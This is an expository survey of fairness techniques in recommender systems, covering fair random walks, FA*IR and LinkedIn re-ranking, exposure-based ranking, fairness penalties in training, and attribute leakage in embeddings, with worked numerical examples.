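Social networks recommend people to one another using training data about who is connected to whom. Several methods turn these connections into embeddings by taking random walks. As *CrossWalk* (2021) explains, an algorithm such as DeepWalk starts at a random person, moves repeatedly from one person to another connected to them, and adjusts the embeddings so that each person's embedding helps predict who comes just before and after them on the walk. Members of a small group appear on few walks, so the model has little data about them.

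Fairwalk, which Rahman and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes how the walk chooses its next step. It sorts a person's connections by group, picks a group with equal probability, and then picks someone within it. If a person has connections in $m$ groups, and $n_g$ of those connections belong to group $g$, each of them has the probability

$$P = \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{n_g}$$

If someone is connected to nine men and one woman, a random walk that treats all connections alike moves from that person to the woman 10% of the time, while Fairwalk moves to her 50% of the time and to each man about 5.6% of the time. According to *FairSNA* (2022), Fairwalk made the groups' presence on the walks fair and reduced bias in recommended connections on two measures, statistical parity and equality of representation. Both measures concern which groups the system recommends, so they don't show whether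 people wanted the connections.

The one woman in this example now appears nine times as often as any of the men, so the model learns about women near this person only from her. If all ten connections were men, Fairwalk would have no woman to choose. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) points out that Fairwalk considers only immediate connections. CrossWalk looks further by giving more weight to links between groups and to links near the boundary of a group, which makes a walk more likely to cross from one group to another.

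### A sampling formula that appears to work backwards

Small changes to a sampling rule can reverse its effect. Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, aim to help items that are both unpopular and from an under-represented group. For each user, their system samples items from the user's own history, favouring rarely chosen ones, and combines the sampled items' embeddings with the user's. The printed probability of sampling item $i$ is proportional to

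$$\exp\!\left(\frac{w_g \log(1/d_i)}{\tau}\right) = d_i^{-w_g/\tau}, \qquad w_g = \frac{1-\alpha}{\pi_g + \epsilon}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of users who chose the item, $\pi_g$ is its group's share of the catalogue, $\tau$ controls how strongly the system favours rare items, $\alpha$ is a fairness setting, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Smaller groups get a larger weight $w_g$, which should raise their items' chances.

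Suppose a user's history contains two items, each chosen by 100 people. One is from a group with 20% of the catalogue and the other from a group with 80%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, their weights are 2.5 and 0.625. The first item's score is $100^{-2.5}$, or 0.00001, and the second's is $100^{-0.625}$, or about 0.056. The item from the smaller group therefore has a chance of about 1 in 5,600, compared with 1 in 2 under equal weights.

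The accompanying proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that $1/d_i$ is greater than 1. But every item in a user's history was chosen by at least one person, so $1/d_i$ is at most 1.

Even so, Raj and colleagues report better results with their sampling rule. On MovieLens, before they added an adversary, it raised a measure of equal exposure across film genres from 0.327 to 0.595, and the hit rate for less popular films from 3.6% to 4.2%. The printed formula is unlikely to have caused these gains. The code may use a different formula, or the gains may come from a separate setting in the experiments that gives under-represented groups at least 10% of exposure. Multiplying each item's score by its group weight, instead of putting the weight in the exponent, would have the intended effect, giving the item from the smaller group an 80% chance of being sampled.

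## What does re-ranking the finished list achieve?

Re-ranking reorders the items a model has scored, or swaps some of them for others, so it can guarantee a small group a share of the places in the final list. Balancing the training data can't guarantee this, because it only changes what the model learns. But re-ranking still depends on the model to identify items that people want.

### A minimum number at every position

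In January 2017, a search for economists on the job site XING returned one woman in the top ten and eleven in the top forty. A recruiter who read only the first ten results would have seen a smaller share of women than one who read all forty. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue for a minimum share of under-represented candidates however far down the list a recruiter reads.

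FA\*IR accepts a list if it could plausibly have come from coin tosses. Let $p$ be the target share of women. At each position, imagine tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, then adding the best remaining woman on heads and the best remaining man on tails. The probability of getting $x$ women or fewer in the first $k$ positions is

$$F(x;k,p) = \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

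The list passes at length $k$ if this probability is above a significance level $\alpha$. With a target of one half women and $\alpha = 0.1$, a list that starts with three men passes, because the probability is 0.125. A list that starts with four men fails, because the probability is 0.0625, so the top four must include at least one woman. The probability of at most one woman in the first six positions is 0.109, so one is still enough. For the first seven positions it is 0.0625, so the minimum rises to two.

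| Positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

To build the list, FA\*IR sorts women and men separately by score. If filling the next position would otherwise leave the list below the minimum number of women, it adds the highest-scoring remaining woman. If not, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate of either gender.

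Testing every position makes a fair list more likely to fail at least once. With the minimums above, about 13% of lists generated by coin tosses fail somewhere in the first ten positions, rather than the intended 10%. FA\*IR corrects for this by lowering $\alpha$ for longer lists. When the target share is one half, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.021 for 100 positions and 0.0096 for 1,000.

Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR on the credit ratings of 1,000 people in Germany. People under 35 were 55% of the pool but only 24% of the top 100. With a target of 60%, the method raised their share to 50%. NDCG, calculated using the ratings as relevance scores, fell by less than 1%, although one person dropped 30 places.

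The test permits the shortfall from 60% to 50% because it allows for chance. With a target of one half, it guarantees only three women in the top ten. It would also leave the six job applicants in Singh and Joachims' example in their original order, with all three men above all three women.

### Matching a target distribution at LinkedIn

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a stricter rule that LinkedIn adopted for its recruiter search. If a group's target share is $p$, the first $k$ positions should contain at least $\lfloor pk \rfloor$ of its members ($pk$ rounded down) and at most $\lceil pk \rceil$ ($pk$ rounded up). The target is the group's share of the people who match the recruiter's criteria, so if 60% of them are women, the target for women is 60%.

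LinkedIn's algorithm fills one position at a time:

1. Find any group that would fall below its minimum at this position. If there are several, choose the one whose next candidate has the highest score.
2. If there is none, consider the groups that are still below their maximum, and again choose the one whose next candidate has the highest score.
3. Add that candidate and move to the next position.

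For the six applicants and a target of one half, the result alternates: man, woman, man, woman, man, woman.

With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age band, this algorithm can miss a group's minimum, because several groups may be due a candidate at the same position. Geyik and colleagues offer alternatives that look ahead, and prove that one of them always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates. LinkedIn used the simpler version because it had only two genders to balance.

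The live test ran for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw re-ranked results and the rest saw the original order.

| | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | within 1% of original |
| Messages accepted | – | within 1% of original |

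*MinSkew* is the logarithm of the ratio of the worse-off gender's share of the results to its target share. With natural logarithms, as in the paper's definition, −0.259 means that this gender typically had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. The paper's worked example uses base-10 logarithms by mistake. If the table does too, the 77% would be about 55%.

The 33% is a poor measure of how biased the original order was, and MinSkew is a better one. With a target of one half, the rule requires one woman and one man in each successive pair of positions, so even a list made by tossing coins would fail at the second position half the time.

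Neither change in messages was statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the method to all its recruiters. The published figures cover messages to all candidates, so they don't show whether more women heard from recruiters.

Geyik and colleagues preferred re-ranking to changing the model because it works with any model, can run as a separate service, and comes after LinkedIn's other filters. Those filters, such as one that removes candidates from the recruiter's own company, could undo a balance achieved earlier.

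### Sharing out attention

LinkedIn's rule balances the number of people from each group at every length of list, but someone still has to come first. In the alternating list of six applicants, the men hold positions one, three and five. Using the attention weights from earlier, $1/\log_2(1+j)$ for position $j$, the two genders receive

$$\text{men: } 1 + 0.50 + 0.39 = 1.89 \qquad \text{women: } 0.63 + 0.43 + 0.36 = 1.42$$

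The men get 57% of the exposure and the women 43%, for a difference in relevance of 0.03. No single order of six people divides attention in exact proportion to relevance, so Singh and Joachims let the system vary the order from one viewing to the next. They look for the probabilities $P_{ij}$ of putting item $i$ in position $j$ that give users the most relevant results overall, while keeping each group's exposure proportional to its relevance:

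$$\max_P \sum_{i}\sum_{j} u_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the relevance of item $i$ and $v_j$ is the attention weight of position $j$. Each item must have exactly one position and each position exactly one item, so every row and column of $P$ adds up to 1. Because the objective and the conditions are linear in $P$, standard linear programming software can solve the problem.

One way to meet the condition for the six applicants is to alternate men and women, starting with a man 57% of the time and a woman 43% of the time. The women then get 49% of the exposure, which matches their share of the total relevance. The attention-weighted relevance is only about 0.4% lower than when all three men come first.

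The condition can be met with so little loss here because the applicants are nearly equal. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) points out that sometimes no ranking can meet the condition. Suppose a list has two items, with relevance 0.9 and 0.1. The first should get nine times as much exposure as the second, but even if it always comes first, it gets only about 1.6 times as much (1/0.63). The paper instead penalises departures from the condition rather than forbidding them.

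The calculation also depends on accurate weights. A service can estimate them by tracking users' eye movements or by swapping items between positions and comparing the clicks. If users pay less attention to the lower positions than the formula assumes, a list that looks balanced still favours whoever is ranked at the top.

### Narrowing the gap between users

Re-ranking can also address the quality gap between users. Li and colleagues, whose Amazon study found that the most active 5% of shoppers got better recommendations than everyone else, proposed choosing all users' lists together. Let $W_{ui}$ be 1 if the system recommends item $i$ to user $u$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_{ui}$ be the model's score. The method solves

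$$\max_W \sum_u\sum_i W_{ui}\,s_{ui} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i W_{ui} = K, \quad \big|\bar Q_{\text{active}} - \bar Q_{\text{others}}\big| \le \varepsilon$$

$K$ is the length of each list, $\bar Q$ is a group's average recommendation quality, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. This is an *integer programme*, a problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Li and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, according to *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022). Because of the limit on the gap, whether one user's list is acceptable depends on everyone else's. With 10,000 users and 100 candidates each, the problem has a million yes-or-no variables.

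Nobody knows in advance what a user will like, so the quality figures have to come from past interactions or the model's own predictions. The limit applies to those figures, but it may not hold for what users do next.

The formula also permits a bad way to close the gap. Take two users who each receive one item.

| User | Candidate | Model's score | Does the user like it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A | 0.90 | Yes |
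| Active | B | 0.88 | No |
| Less active | C | 0.70 | No |
| Less active | D | 0.50 | Yes |

Ranking by score gives the active user A and the other user C, so only the active user gets something they like. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the system could replace C with D, which would give both users something they like and a total score of 1.40. It could also replace A with B, which would give neither user something they like but would raise the total to 1.58. The programme maximises the total score, so it replaces A with B.

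Levelling down of this kind was apparently not the main effect on the Amazon data. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues significantly narrowed the gap and improved recommendations overall. The less active users were 95% of the total, so overall quality could hardly have improved unless theirs did. An engineer working with other data could rule out levelling down by also requiring that neither group's average quality fall below a set level.

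### When good candidates are missing

A re-ranker usually receives a shortlist from the model, perhaps the 20 or 100 items with the highest scores. If the target is three items from a small group but the model shortlisted only one, reordering cannot meet the target.

In their 2026 study, Mansoury and colleagues had FA\*IR and three other re-rankers produce lists of ten from the top 20, 50 or 100 items. Longer shortlists made exposure more equal but reduced accuracy. On MovieLens, one of the methods also took 3.7 times as long with 100 items as with 20.

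Even a very long shortlist is of little use if the scores within the small group are uninformative. In the theorem by Fedorova and colleagues, the model predicts 0 for every minority user on every item. A re-ranker could still reserve three places for items from the minority's set, but it would have to choose them at random. If that set contains 500 items and a user would enjoy ten of them, the three places yield 0.06 good recommendations on average, so the re-ranker would fill its quota but help almost nobody.

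Changing the training data can improve re-ranked lists more than giving the re-ranker a longer shortlist. Mansoury and colleagues replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, so that a 4 counts for less on a film that most people gave a 5. This weakens the advantage that popular items get from their many high ratings. With a model trained on the percentiles and 20 candidates per user, a re-ranker called FairMatch recommended 33.5% of the MovieLens films to at least one person, with an NDCG of 0.11. With a model trained on the original ratings and 100 candidates per user, it recommended 25.3% of the films, with an NDCG of 0.068.

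The choice of model can matter as much as the re-ranker. On the beer-review data, Li, Feng and colleagues applied four re-rankers to LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of users and items, and tuned each to keep about 90% of the original NDCG. The Gini coefficient of breweries' exposure fell from 0.97 to between 0.81 and 0.92. SASRec, a recommender that learns from the order of each user's interactions, had a coefficient of 0.76 without re-ranking and was also more accurate. But on the Amazon video-game data, the best re-ranker lowered LightGCN's coefficient from 0.92 to 0.38, below SASRec's 0.45.

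### Do quotas ignore relevance?

Critics object that a quota moves less relevant items above more relevant ones, and by the model's scores, it often does. FA\*IR and LinkedIn's algorithm pick the highest-scoring members of each group, but both will pass over a higher-scoring item to meet a group's minimum.

However, the scores are only estimates of relevance, and sparse data skews them. In the earlier example of regularisation, an item with only three fans scored 0.23, no matter how keen they were. Placing it above an item that scored 0.5 appears to reduce accuracy, but it gives those fans a better list.

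Plentiful data can also be misleading. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of ranking pilots by flight hours. If airlines give black pilots fewer chances to fly, those pilots' lower totals partly reflect that treatment.

This reply justifies a correction only about as large as the error in the scores. A quota may overcorrect, since some rare items score poorly because few people like them. If a group's scores are noisy as well as too low, a quota raises the whole group without helping to identify its best items.

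Offline tests can't settle how much a quota reduces relevance. The test data favour popular items too, so Mansoury and colleagues caution that a drop in measured accuracy need not mean worse recommendations. A live test is more informative, because if people choose the promoted items as often as they chose the items they replaced, the model had scored the promoted items too low. LinkedIn's test is encouraging, since re-ranking changed many lists without a detectable change in accepted messages. But recruiters who read far down the page might have found the same people in either order.

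### What happens after retraining

Through the feedback loop, a re-ranker might teach the model to recommend a small group more often by itself.

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, simulated re-ranking for music after interviewing nine artists, seven of them men. All nine wanted platforms to promote women's music, but gradually, so that listeners would not object and leave. The researchers trained Hu and colleagues' matrix factorisation method on Last.fm records of solo artists. Women were 25.4% of the artists it recommended, almost exactly their share of users' listening. But on average the first woman appeared 6.8 places below the top of the list, and the first man 0.6 places below.

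Some of that difference arises because there are fewer women to recommend. Even random recommendations put the first woman 3.3 places down on average. The rest is probably due to listeners whose lists contain hardly any women, which moves the average position of the first woman further down.

The re-ranker moves every male artist down by a fixed number of places, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 7$, a female artist fewer than seven places below the top man overtakes him. In each of 20 rounds, the simulated users played all of the top ten artists on their re-ranked lists, and the model was retrained on the result.

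With $\lambda = 7$, women's share of recommendations rose almost 2 percentage points above their share of the original listening, and the average positions of the first woman and first man became roughly equal. With $\lambda = 20$, the share rose by more than 6 points. Both shares are far from the even split some of the artists had suggested. Compared with no re-ranking, NDCG was on average 4.9% lower with $\lambda = 7$ and 15% lower with $\lambda = 20$.

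The re-ranker also had fewer artists to move in later rounds, because the model had begun to rank women higher on its own. This was almost inevitable given the assumption that everyone plays all ten artists. Real listeners skip songs, so the model would learn more slowly from them, and it might learn to rank women lower if listeners mostly skipped the promoted artists. Ferraro and colleagues propose studying listeners' reactions next.

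A longer simulation gives mixed results. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) followed two re-rankers for 50 rounds, treating popular and less popular items as the groups. xQuAD adds less popular items to each list, and the other re-ranker matches the popularity of a user's recommendations to that of the items in their history. In every round, each user picked one item at random from a list of 30.

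On MovieLens 1M, both re-rankers reduced popularity bias throughout, but only when the weight controlling their strength was set high. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews with far fewer interactions per user, even high weights sometimes had little effect. Re-ranking was meant to address the problem of having little data per user, so the result is discouraging for the systems that need it most.

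This simulation applied the re-rankers in every round, so it does not test whether the benefit would last if they were switched off. It might not, because *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that a fix applied at a single point leaves the feedback loop running, and the loop can bring the disparity back. The tutorial also argues that applying the fix continually may reduce engagement in the short term but can bring benefits later if it keeps creators from leaving.

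Even continual correction may not eliminate unfairness. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Akpinar and co-authors of a network that recommends people to one another, as LinkedIn does. Fairness measures helped overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run. There is even less evidence on how such measures affect performance over the long term. Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies with several rounds of retraining or a live test, but only six of them measured both fairness and performance.

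## What does a fairness penalty in training do?

A fairness penalty changes what the model minimises during training. Let $E$ be the average prediction error and $U$ a measure of unfairness, such as the difference between two groups' errors. Instead of minimising $E$ alone, the model minimises

$$E + w\,U$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in unfairness. Training changes the embeddings in small steps against the gradient, which becomes

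$$\nabla E + w\,\nabla U$$

The term $\nabla E$ moves predictions towards the recorded ratings, and $w\,\nabla U$ moves them in the direction that makes the groups more alike. The system needs users' group labels during training but, unlike most re-rankers, doesn't need them when it makes recommendations.

### The 90/10 example with a penalty

Return to the film that ninety people rate 4 and ten rate 2. The majority's squared error is $E_{\text{maj}} = (4-x)^2$ and the minority's is $E_{\text{min}} = (2-x)^2$. With the absolute difference between them as the penalty, the model minimises

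$$0.9\,E_{\text{maj}} + 0.1\,E_{\text{min}} + w\,\left|E_{\text{maj}} - E_{\text{min}}\right|$$

As long as the prediction is above 3, the minority has the larger error, and the expression equals

$$(0.9 - w)\,E_{\text{maj}} + (0.1 + w)\,E_{\text{min}}$$

The penalty therefore shifts weight from the majority to the minority. As $w$ increases, the best prediction is $3.8 - 2w$ until it reaches 3.

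| Weight of the penalty | Prediction | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 or more | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a penalty weight of 0.4, each group counts for half, as it did under equal group weights. Raising the penalty weight further does not change the prediction, because below 3 the majority would have the larger error and the penalty would push the prediction back up. Re-balancing has no such limit, so if each minority rating counted eighteen times instead of nine, the prediction would fall to 2.67 and the majority would become the worse-served group.

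The 3.2 gap between the two groups' errors closed because the minority's error fell by 2.24 and the majority's rose by 0.96. So 30% of the improvement in measured fairness came from *levelling down*, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

### When nobody gains

Levelling down can also account for the whole improvement. In the earlier example, the two groups' squared errors cannot fall below 0.25 and 1, however much data there is. If the minority is the harder group to predict and the model already predicts both groups as well as possible, the penalty can narrow the gap only by making predictions for the majority worse.

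If the prediction for the majority is wrong by $d$ stars, the average error rises by $0.9\,d^2$ and the penalty falls by $w\,d^2$. With a weight $w$ below 0.9, the model keeps $d$ at 0 and the penalty has no effect. With a weight just above 0.9, the model mispredicts the majority's ratings by 0.87 stars, which gives both groups a squared error of 1. This closes the gap without changing the minority's predictions.

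An engineer who tracks only the gap would count this as a success. Defining $U$ as the larger of the two groups' errors, instead of the difference between them, avoids the problem here because raising the majority's error no longer lowers the penalty. In the film example, that penalty still brings the prediction to 3.0 at a weight of 0.8 or more.

### Penalties on error

Yao and Huang trained matrix factorisation with each of their four measures as a penalty, and also with the difference between women's and men's average scores, which they call non-parity. They gave every penalty a weight of 1. The gradient of an absolute value jumps at zero, which makes training unstable, so they squared any difference smaller than 1. This smoothing leaves a small gap. In the film example, a squared penalty with a weight of 1 would settle at 3.05 instead of 3.

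These penalties act on each group's average for each course, so they push harder on each prediction for the group with fewer ratings. If two women and fifty men rated a course, the value penalty moves each woman's prediction 25 times as strongly as each man's.

The table gives results for the simulated course data with both kinds of imbalance. The researchers compared predictions for unseen courses with the students' true average preferences.

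| Penalty | Prediction error | Value unfairness | Absolute unfairness | Under-estimation | Over-estimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
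| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

The value penalty cut value unfairness by 62% and more than halved the prediction error, so there was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One likely reason is that each rating was +1 or −1, a noisy measure of what a student likes. The penalty compares averages over several students, which are less noisy, and it uses gender, which the standard model does not.

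The non-parity penalty reduced the difference between women's and men's average scores but raised value unfairness, underestimation and overestimation. The two groups had different tastes in the simulation, so forcing their average scores together introduced errors.

The gains on real ratings were much smaller. Yao and Huang took five genres from MovieLens 1M with a noticeable difference between women and men, such as romance and action, and kept the 2,953 users who had rated at least 50 of those films. The value penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223, about 5%. The penalties on absolute unfairness, underestimation and overestimation each reduced the measure they targeted by 2% to 5%, and prediction error hardly changed. Only non-parity fell sharply, from 0.036 to 0.010.

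Part of the remaining unfairness is probably noise that no penalty can remove. The MovieLens test used individual ratings because nobody knows the viewers' true preferences. If five women in the test set rated a film and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star, their average will typically be off by about 0.45 stars, which is more than all the measured unfairness.

These penalties also do nothing for the people who supply the items. In the 2026 comparison by Li, Feng and colleagues, FOCF probably left more video-game providers without any exposure. FOCF appears to be the penalty method described here, since its initials match the paper's subtitle, *Fairness Objectives for Collaborative Filtering*.

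### Penalties on dependence

Kamishima's group aimed at independence, so their penalties compare the groups' predicted scores and ignore whether the predictions are right. Let $m_G$ and $\sigma_G$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores for group $G$, and $\pi_G$ its share of the ratings. *Mean matching* penalises the squared difference between the means:

$$U_{\text{mean}} = (m_G - m_H)^2$$

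As *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains, two later penalties cover the standard deviation as well, on the assumption that scores follow normal distributions. *Distribution matching* uses the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap:

$$U_{\text{dist}} = \frac{(m_G - m_H)^2}{4(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_H^2)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_H^2}{2\,\sigma_G\,\sigma_H}$$

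The third penalty is *mutual information*, the amount that a score reveals about the group. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of all scores together, it is

$$U_{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\sigma^2 - \pi_G\ln\sigma_G^2 - \pi_H\ln\sigma_H^2\right)$$

Suppose both groups' scores average 3 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. The mean-matching penalty is 0, and the distribution-matching penalty is 0.11 regardless of group size. The mutual-information penalty is 0.11 if the groups are equal in size, but only 0.03 if the first group supplies 10% of the ratings. At the same weight, the mutual-information penalty therefore does less to reduce differences that involve a small group.

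In *Independence Enhanced Recommender System by a Post-Process Approach*, Kamishima and Akaho tested mean matching on film ratings and a survey of sushi preferences. They measured dependence as the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves.

| Data and groups | Average error, before → after | Dependence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, women and men | 0.691 → 0.694 | 0.032 → 0.005 |
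| MovieLens, older and newer films | 0.687 → 0.697 | 0.166 → 0.027 |
| Flixster, most popular 1% of films and the rest | 0.645 → 0.653 | 0.142 → 0.017 |
| Sushi, teenagers and older people | 0.918 → 0.926 | 0.245 → 0.026 |
| Sushi, women and men | 0.922 → 0.925 | 0.074 → 0.032 |
| Sushi, seafood and other kinds | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.331 → 0.200 |

In most cases, dependence fell substantially and error rose slightly. The researchers attribute the increase in error to the loss of information. Older films, for example, get higher ratings because people mostly keep watching the good ones, so a film's age helps predict its rating. The design may also have contributed, because it gives each group its own complete set of embeddings. Women's ratings then train only the women's half of the model, and a small group has little data to train its own set.

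Kamishima and Akaho also tried a simple correction after ordinary training. It shifts and rescales each group's scores to match the overall mean $m$ and standard deviation:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_G}\,(\hat r - m_G) + m$$

On MovieLens, this reduced the dependence on gender to 0.005, the same level as the penalty achieved, with slightly less error. But it applies the same shift and rescaling to every score a woman receives, so her films stay in the same order and the recommendations do not change. Training with mean matching can have the same result, because the model can adjust the constants it adds to each group's scores. For groups of users, low dependence in the pooled scores is therefore poor evidence that anyone sees different films.

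For groups of items, the same shift does change the lists. Lowering the scores of the most popular films moves other films above them.

### Popular items, and a penalty combined with balanced sampling

The Flixster test used an item-side penalty. The most popular 1% of films had 47.2% of the ratings, and mean matching removed most of the difference between their predicted scores and those of the other films.

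Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021) addressed popularity bias in two places at once. Many recommenders learn from pairs of items, one that the user chose and one that they did not, and the chosen item is usually the more popular. In the Douban data described earlier, the top 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions. If the unchosen item is drawn at random from the catalogue, about 69% of pairs combine a chosen item from the top 20% with an unchosen item from outside it, and under 3% do the reverse. A model trained on such pairs can do well just by preferring popular items.

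Their sampling step balances pairs in which the chosen item is the more popular one with pairs in which it is the less popular one. Their penalty then reduces the correlation between the model's relevance scores and item popularity. The two methods complement each other because balanced pairs give the model examples of people preferring a less popular item, while a penalty alone can only discourage it from following popularity. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization* (2020) also combines sampling with a penalty, but for minority providers.

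A penalty of this kind can be too strong. Some items are popular because most people like them, and forcing the correlation to zero would discard that information as well.

### A penalty on pairs at Google

Beutel and colleagues used a penalty to try to close the gap in pairwise accuracy that they had found in Google's recommender, between a small subgroup of items and the rest. For each pair of items from their randomised experiment, let $A$ be the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score. Let $B$ be 1 if the clicked item belongs to the subgroup and −1 if it does not. The penalty is

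$$U_{\text{pair}} = \left|\text{Corr}(A, B)\right|$$

Suppose the clicked item belongs to the subgroup in two pairs, with margins of −0.2 and 0, and does not in two other pairs, with margins of 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation is −0.93, so the penalty is close to its maximum of 1. The penalty would be 0 if both kinds of clicked item had the same average margin.

Equal average margins do not guarantee equal accuracy. Margins of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.65 average 0.15, as do margins of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, but the model ranks the clicked item first in only one pair of the first set and in all three pairs of the second. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their method guarantees pairwise fairness, and say they chose it because it works well in practice and is easy to use.

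They used half of the random pairs for the penalty and the other half for testing. The advantage of the other items changed as follows:

| Pairs compared | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Between the groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within each group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

Accuracy rose for the subgroup's items. For the other items, it fell to roughly what it was when they were compared with one another. This suggests that the original model had gained accuracy by using group membership as a shortcut.

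The penalty worked partly by promoting subgroup items in general. The original model ranked these items above others about as often as users preferred them. The new model did so more often, so some users must have seen more subgroup items than they wanted. The researchers hope that better accuracy will reduce this problem, since a more accurate model could raise only the items that each user would like.

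Overall engagement did not change in most of the live experiments. This is reassuring for the company but is weak evidence about the people most affected, because the subgroup is so small that even a large change in how users responded to its items would barely affect the total.

Google could not use re-ranking for this system because it knew the group of only a small percentage of items, whereas the penalty needs group labels only for the training pairs it applies to.

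### Too few examples in a batch

Training usually estimates the gradient from a *batch*, a small random sample of the data. Suppose a batch has ninety majority users and ten minority users, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 star. Even if the model serves both groups equally well, their mean errors in the batch will differ by about 0.27 stars on average. The penalty includes this chance difference as if it were unfairness, which pushes the model in a random direction.

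Small groups make the measured gap much noisier. If 0.2% of clicks are on a subgroup's items, a batch of 1,000 clicks contains two of them on average, and about one batch in seven contains none. Beutel and colleagues therefore resampled their pairs so that the clicked item came from the subgroup about half of the time. Signs of this noise include a measured gap that jumps from batch to batch and repeated training runs that end with very different gaps. Larger batches reduce the noise, as does averaging the gap over many batches.

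### Fair on the training data only

A model can reduce a fairness penalty without becoming fairer to people whose ratings it has not seen. If only one woman rated a course, the value penalty compares her error with the men's average error. The model can make the two errors match by adjusting her embedding, which does not improve its predictions for other women. Yao and Huang found that reductions in unfairness did not always carry over to held-out ratings when the data were especially sparse, as they often are for under-represented groups.

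If unfairness keeps decreasing on the training data but stays level on held-out data, that is a sign the model is overfitting to the fairness penalty. The penalty's effectiveness also depends on the quality of the data. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) found that manipulated data could make recommendations less fair even when the recommender used a fairness penalty.

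### Choosing the weight

A penalty weight that suits one system is a poor guide to the weight another needs. Yao and Huang used a weight of 1 and Kamishima and Akaho used 100, but their penalties measure different things on different scales. Even rescaling ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 changes a weight's effect, because it divides squared errors by 16 but value unfairness by only 4. The same weight then makes the penalty count four times as much relative to the squared error.

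Developers usually train the model with several penalty weights and compare the quality of each group's recommendations on held-out data. This takes a lot of computation, since every weight requires its own training run and the penalty slows each run down. On the small simulated dataset, Yao and Huang's model took 13 seconds to train without a penalty and 44 seconds with the value unfairness penalty.

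*Constrained training* replaces the weight with a limit $\varepsilon$ on unfairness. After each step, the system adjusts the weight according to how far the model is from the limit:

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \eta\,(U - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while unfairness exceeds the limit and falls when unfairness is below it. In the film example, a limit of 1.6 on the gap gives a weight of 0.2 and a prediction of 3.4. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, but it can still cause levelling down. When the minority's ratings are inherently harder to predict, a limit of zero forces the model to mispredict the majority's ratings by the same 0.87 stars.

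## Can a recommender be trained not to encode a user's group?

A recommender can be trained to remove most information about a user's group from its embeddings, but seldom all of it. Adversarial training trains the recommender against a second model that predicts the group from the user's embedding. This makes the group much harder to recover, but a newly trained classifier can often still predict it better than chance. Even a recommender that encodes nothing about the group may give its members poor recommendations.

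### Why leaving out the attribute is not enough

A recommender that never receives users' gender can still encode it, because men and women differ somewhat in what they watch. Suppose that women are 28% of users, as in MovieLens 1M, and that 60% of women but only 20% of men have watched a certain film. A user who has watched it then has a 54% probability of being a woman. For a user who has watched three such films, the probability rises to 91%, assuming that people of the same gender choose among them independently.

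An embedding summarises a user's whole history, so it can combine many clues to the user's group. Researchers call this *attribute leakage*. They measure it by training a classifier, known as an attacker, to predict the attribute from the finished embeddings. For gender, a common score is the AUC, the probability that the attacker rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

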